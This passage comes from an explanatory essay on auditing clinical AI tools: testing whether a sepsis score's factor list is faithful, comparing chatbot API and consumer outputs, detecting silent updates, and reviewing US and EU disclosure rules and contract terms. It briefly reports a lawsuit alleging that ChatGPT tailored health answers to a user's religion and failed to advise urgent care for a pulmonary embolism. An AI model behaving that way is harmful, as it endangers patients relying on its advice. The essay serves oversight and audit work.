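| Systolic pressure replaced | Average fall of 6.1 points, against the vendor's figure of 6.0 | Control passed |
| Original records sent again | All 200 scores identical | No sign of an update |
| Respiratory rate listed as increasing the risk | Confirmed in 133 of 140 records | Claim supported |
| Lactate missing from the list | Score moves by 6 points or more in 20 of 50 records | List incomplete |

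Replacing the respiratory rate lowered the score by at least 3 points in 126 of the 140 records, raised it by at least 3 points in four and changed it by less than 3 points in ten. For those ten, the hospital replaced the rate and the systolic pressure together and compared the result with replacing the pressure alone. In seven of them, the rate had an effect of at least 3 points, so the low pressure had been masking it. This took only ten more queries, because the hospital had already tested pressure alone as one of the 12 factors. Adding these seven records to the 126 gives 133 out of 140, with an interval of about 90% to 98%, which is above the pass mark.

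The hospital would report that the list is usually right about respiratory rate but sometimes omits lactate when it had a large effect. It should not average the two findings into one faithfulness score, because a doctor needs to know which part of the screen to distrust. The report should also give the versions, dates, replacement values, raw scores and any departures from the plan, including tests that went wrong. The vendor can then rerun the four records in which the listed direction was wrong and may find the fault quickly.

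### Products that accept no invented patients

Many hospitals could not run this audit today. The sepsis model on Epic's Nebula service, described at the start, scores the patients in the hospital's own records once an hour, so there is no obvious way to enter an invented patient. The hospital could ask the vendor to connect the model to a test copy of the record system and fill it with fictional patients. This would also test the software that selects and prepares the measurements. An interface that accepts 22 finished values would bypass that software.

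A hospital without a test copy can compare successive scores for the same patient. If a lactate result arrives between two and three o'clock and nothing else in the record changes, the change in score shows the effect of that result. But doctors often order a lactate test because a patient is getting worse, so the breathing and blood pressure will usually have changed as well. Pairs of scores where only the lactate changed will therefore be few, and they are unlikely to be typical.

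Preprocessing is a harder obstacle because the auditor may not know that it exists. FDA published the ImmunoScore's preprocessing, but for consumer chatbots even the list of inputs is uncertain. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) describe trying to test whether health chatbots answer different kinds of users differently. They built simulated users with different locations, browsing contexts and beliefs, but the chatbots' makers did not disclose whether location, cookies, account history or subscription tier affected the answers. The team also could not always reset a session to a clean state. If two simulated users got different answers, nobody could tell whether the cause was the user's profile, some other signal or chance.

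The paper reports no measurements, so it is evidence about the obstacles to testing the chatbots, not about the chatbots themselves. Terms of service, rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHA challenges also restricted large-scale testing in the browser. According to the paper, breaking the terms of service is generally a civil matter, but a platform may respond by closing the account, blocking the researcher's IP address or suing. A hospital is in a stronger position than an outside researcher if its contract with the vendor allows this kind of testing.

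### Testing a different product from the one patients use

The obvious way around a chatbot's browser restrictions is to use the vendor's API, its interface for software. The model behind it may have the same name, but Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, found systematic differences. They sent 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each through the API and three times through ChatGPT, using fresh sessions with no stored history:

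| | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Answers that asked the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |
| Clinical concepts added to the question | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

ChatGPT asked for more information than the API on one model and less on the other, so an auditor can't measure the difference once and then correct for it. The clinical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, two answers from the same route shared 65% of their combined clinical concepts on average, and two answers from different routes shared 62%, so most of the variation was ordinary variation between repeats. An API audit may be a fair guide to which diagnoses a chatbot raises. An audit of explanations depends on whether the same facts influence the answer on both routes, which Pu and colleagues did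 not test.

The differences are probably larger in daily use, since ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations and connected medical records. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care during a pulmonary embolism. A test in clean sessions could not have reproduced the alleged behavior.

In August 2026, the team selected ChatGPT's Health feature for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health, so a parent asking about a child might get a different product from a patient asking about themselves. An auditor should therefore enter a small sample of the test records by hand through the interface that patients or doctors use, and compare the measured effects with those from the API.

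### Detecting a changed model

Pu and colleagues collected their main results in April 2026. By August, one of the two models they had tested was no longer available in ChatGPT. An audit at 1,000 queries a day would have been about half finished when the model became unavailable. An auditor would notice a model's removal, but Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that model versions, hidden instructions and safety filters can all change without notice, so a harmful behaviour may disappear or return between two tests.

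The hospital can easily detect changes to a repeatable risk score by sending the same 50 records every week and comparing the scores. If an update changes the scores of 5% of patients, 50 randomly chosen records have a 92% chance of including at least one affected patient. A year of these checks takes 2,600 queries, as many as the audit itself.

A test of a chatbot has to allow for varying answers. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) borrows the idea of control materials, the standard samples that a laboratory measures repeatedly to check its instruments. The panel consists of 190 forced choices. In each, ChatGPT 5.4 was asked to imagine two things as solid objects of the same size and choose the harder one. The things compared included ten materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five ideas that come up in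 sensitive conversations with patients: life, kindness, silence, justice and death.

A Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into a scale. It gives each item a value θ, chosen so that the probability of item i beating item j is

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The difference between two values is the log-odds of choosing one item over the other, the same quantity that contrastive erasure uses. Harada fixed marshmallow at 0 and steel at 100, and on that scale kindness scored 14 and death scored 87. A hospital could rerun the panel after an update to see whether any values had changed.

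ChatGPT gave the same answer for all 64 pairs that the panel repeated. Changing the style or language of the prompt reversed none of 36 choices, while changing the broader framing of the task reversed three. The prompt can therefore affect the results, so a hospital that rewrites it has to establish a new baseline. A model running on local hardware gave the same answer for 58 of the 64 repeated pairs and rated polycarbonate harder than steel, which should prompt a closer look.

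Harada ran the panel in a single session and never repeated it across a known update, so the study sets a baseline but does not show that the panel detects change. Perfect agreement may be a weakness, because a model that strongly favors one option in every choice can shift considerably before any choice flips. There is also no known connection between how hard a model judges justice to be and how it interprets a lactate result. Harada accepts that the scale is an artificial metaphor and suggests clinical ones for future panels.

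For the sepsis case, it would make more sense to show the chatbot two short patient descriptions and ask which patient is more likely to have sepsis. Some pairs should be obvious, to check that the test works, and many should be close, because close choices are the first to change. Stable answers would not prove that the explanations had stayed the same, so after any update the hospital should also rerun a small part of the audit, including the hint test.

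### What vendors must disclose in December 2026

The law gives a hospital less help than it might expect. Three sets of rules come closest to the subject:

| Rule | What it asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Enough information for a clinician to review the basis of a recommendation | Final, but not binding |
| US certification rule on source attributes | General facts about predictive tools in certified record systems | In force until 28 December |
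| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 86 | Information for hospitals, and explanations for some affected people | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

None of them requires a vendor to show that an explanation is faithful, and none gives a hospital the right to test one.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. One of the four conditions is that the software lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, without relying mainly on the software. FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the data, the algorithm's development and its validation in plain language, and that the output identify missing or unexpected values. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition, partly because it does not show the doctor which key variables influenced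 its recommendation.

A vendor that wants to avoid device regulation therefore has a good reason to display key variables. The guidance does not require evidence that these variables determined the output, so a plausible list could meet the condition as well as a faithful one. Displaying variables would not exempt the sepsis score, however. FDA gives software that detects sepsis and raises an alert as an example of a device, because a doctor in an emergency has too little time to review its reasoning. The guidance does not cover the duties that apply to devices, which for the ImmunoScore include the labelling described earlier.

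The certification rule comes from ONC, the federal office that sets standards for electronic health records. ONC's *Decision support* states that a developer who supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified product must also supply the tool's "source attributes", even if another company made it. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), these include the intended use, known risks, training data, inputs and external validation. These attributes describe the tool in general, so they would not show whether its explanation for a given patient was right, but they could help an auditor decide what to test.

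That duty will end on 28 December 2026 under a final rule that ONC published on 28 October. The rule also removes the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That may well be true of doctors at the bedside, but an auditor needs the information only once. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

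In the EU, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article sets no test for whether the explanations are correct.

Article 86 of the Act gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. The hospital is responsible for the explanation because it makes the decision. It could therefore owe a patient an explanation based on the vendor's factor list but have no right under the Act to check that list. The Act gives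 public authorities the power to have a system tested.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, on which Article 86 depends, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What to put in the contract

The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects that much of what certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts, and advises providers to review theirs. The best time to ask is before signing. For an audit like the one above, the contract should include:

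- permission to submit invented and edited records, and to publish the results;
- a test interface that uses the same preprocessing as the live product;
- a version number with every score, notice of updates, and access to the old version until the hospital has tested the new one;
- a query allowance that matches the planned audit, with unrounded scores where they exist;
- the source attributes, the reference values behind the attributions and the rule for leaving factors off the list.

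Vendors will reasonably object to some of this. Unlimited queries would let a competitor copy the model, and Liu and Yang's audits show how closely a formula can reproduce one. A limit on queries and a ban on building competing products would address most of that concern. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, so it makes sense for hospitals that use the same version to share one audit.

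Researchers without a contract need help from regulators or the platforms. Gorijavolu and colleagues call for safe-harbour programmes that would let approved teams test products at scale without the threat of legal action. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers to provide an API that reproduces what consumers get. Safe harbour would not speed up testing through a browser, and a faithful API would not help someone whose contract forbids testing.

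### Whether explanations deserve the effort

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should not rely on explanations of individual predictions, because current methods cannot reassure a doctor about a particular patient. People who see a heat map tend to assume that the model used the same features of the image they would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend rigorous validation of the model's performance instead, much as doctors trust drugs that worked in trials even when nobody fully understands the mechanism. They still see a use for explanation methods in examining a model's overall behaviour.

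A randomised experiment supports their doubts about bedside use. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some also saw heat maps of the chest X-ray that were meant to expose the bias.

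| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the benefit could be moderate or nothing. The test used written cases and one kind of explanation. A list of named factors might work better, because "age over 80" is easier to recognise as a bad reason than a coloured patch. But the two diabetes specialists who read Cedar's written explanations also repeated most of its errors.

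These results are a reason to test explanations before doctors see them. Performance validation is necessary, but it requires patients with known outcomes, and an error that affects a small group may not show in the average results. An auditor can use queries to look for such an error before anyone is harmed. Doctors will also read any list of reasons the vendor displays, and sometimes act on it. If the list fails an audit, the hospital can ask the vendor to correct or hide it, and keep using the score if the score has proved accurate.

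*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Rudin, 2019) would avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. It points out that an explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. It also argues that for tables of meaningful measurements, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. Liu and Yang's stroke models fit this view, since the logistic regressions were about as accurate as the boosted trees and neural networks. A hospital buying a sepsis score should ask the vendor how much accuracy a simple model would lose. The argument doesn't extend easily to chatbots and image classifiers, which have no equally capable simple alternative.

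An interpretable model on a vendor's server would still need an audit, because the hospital could not see whether the published formula was the one in use. The audit would take far fewer queries, though. If the model is a logistic regression with 25 inputs and the interface returns exact probabilities, an auditor can recover the whole formula with 26 queries. A few dozen more on other records would be a good check that nothing else affects the score.
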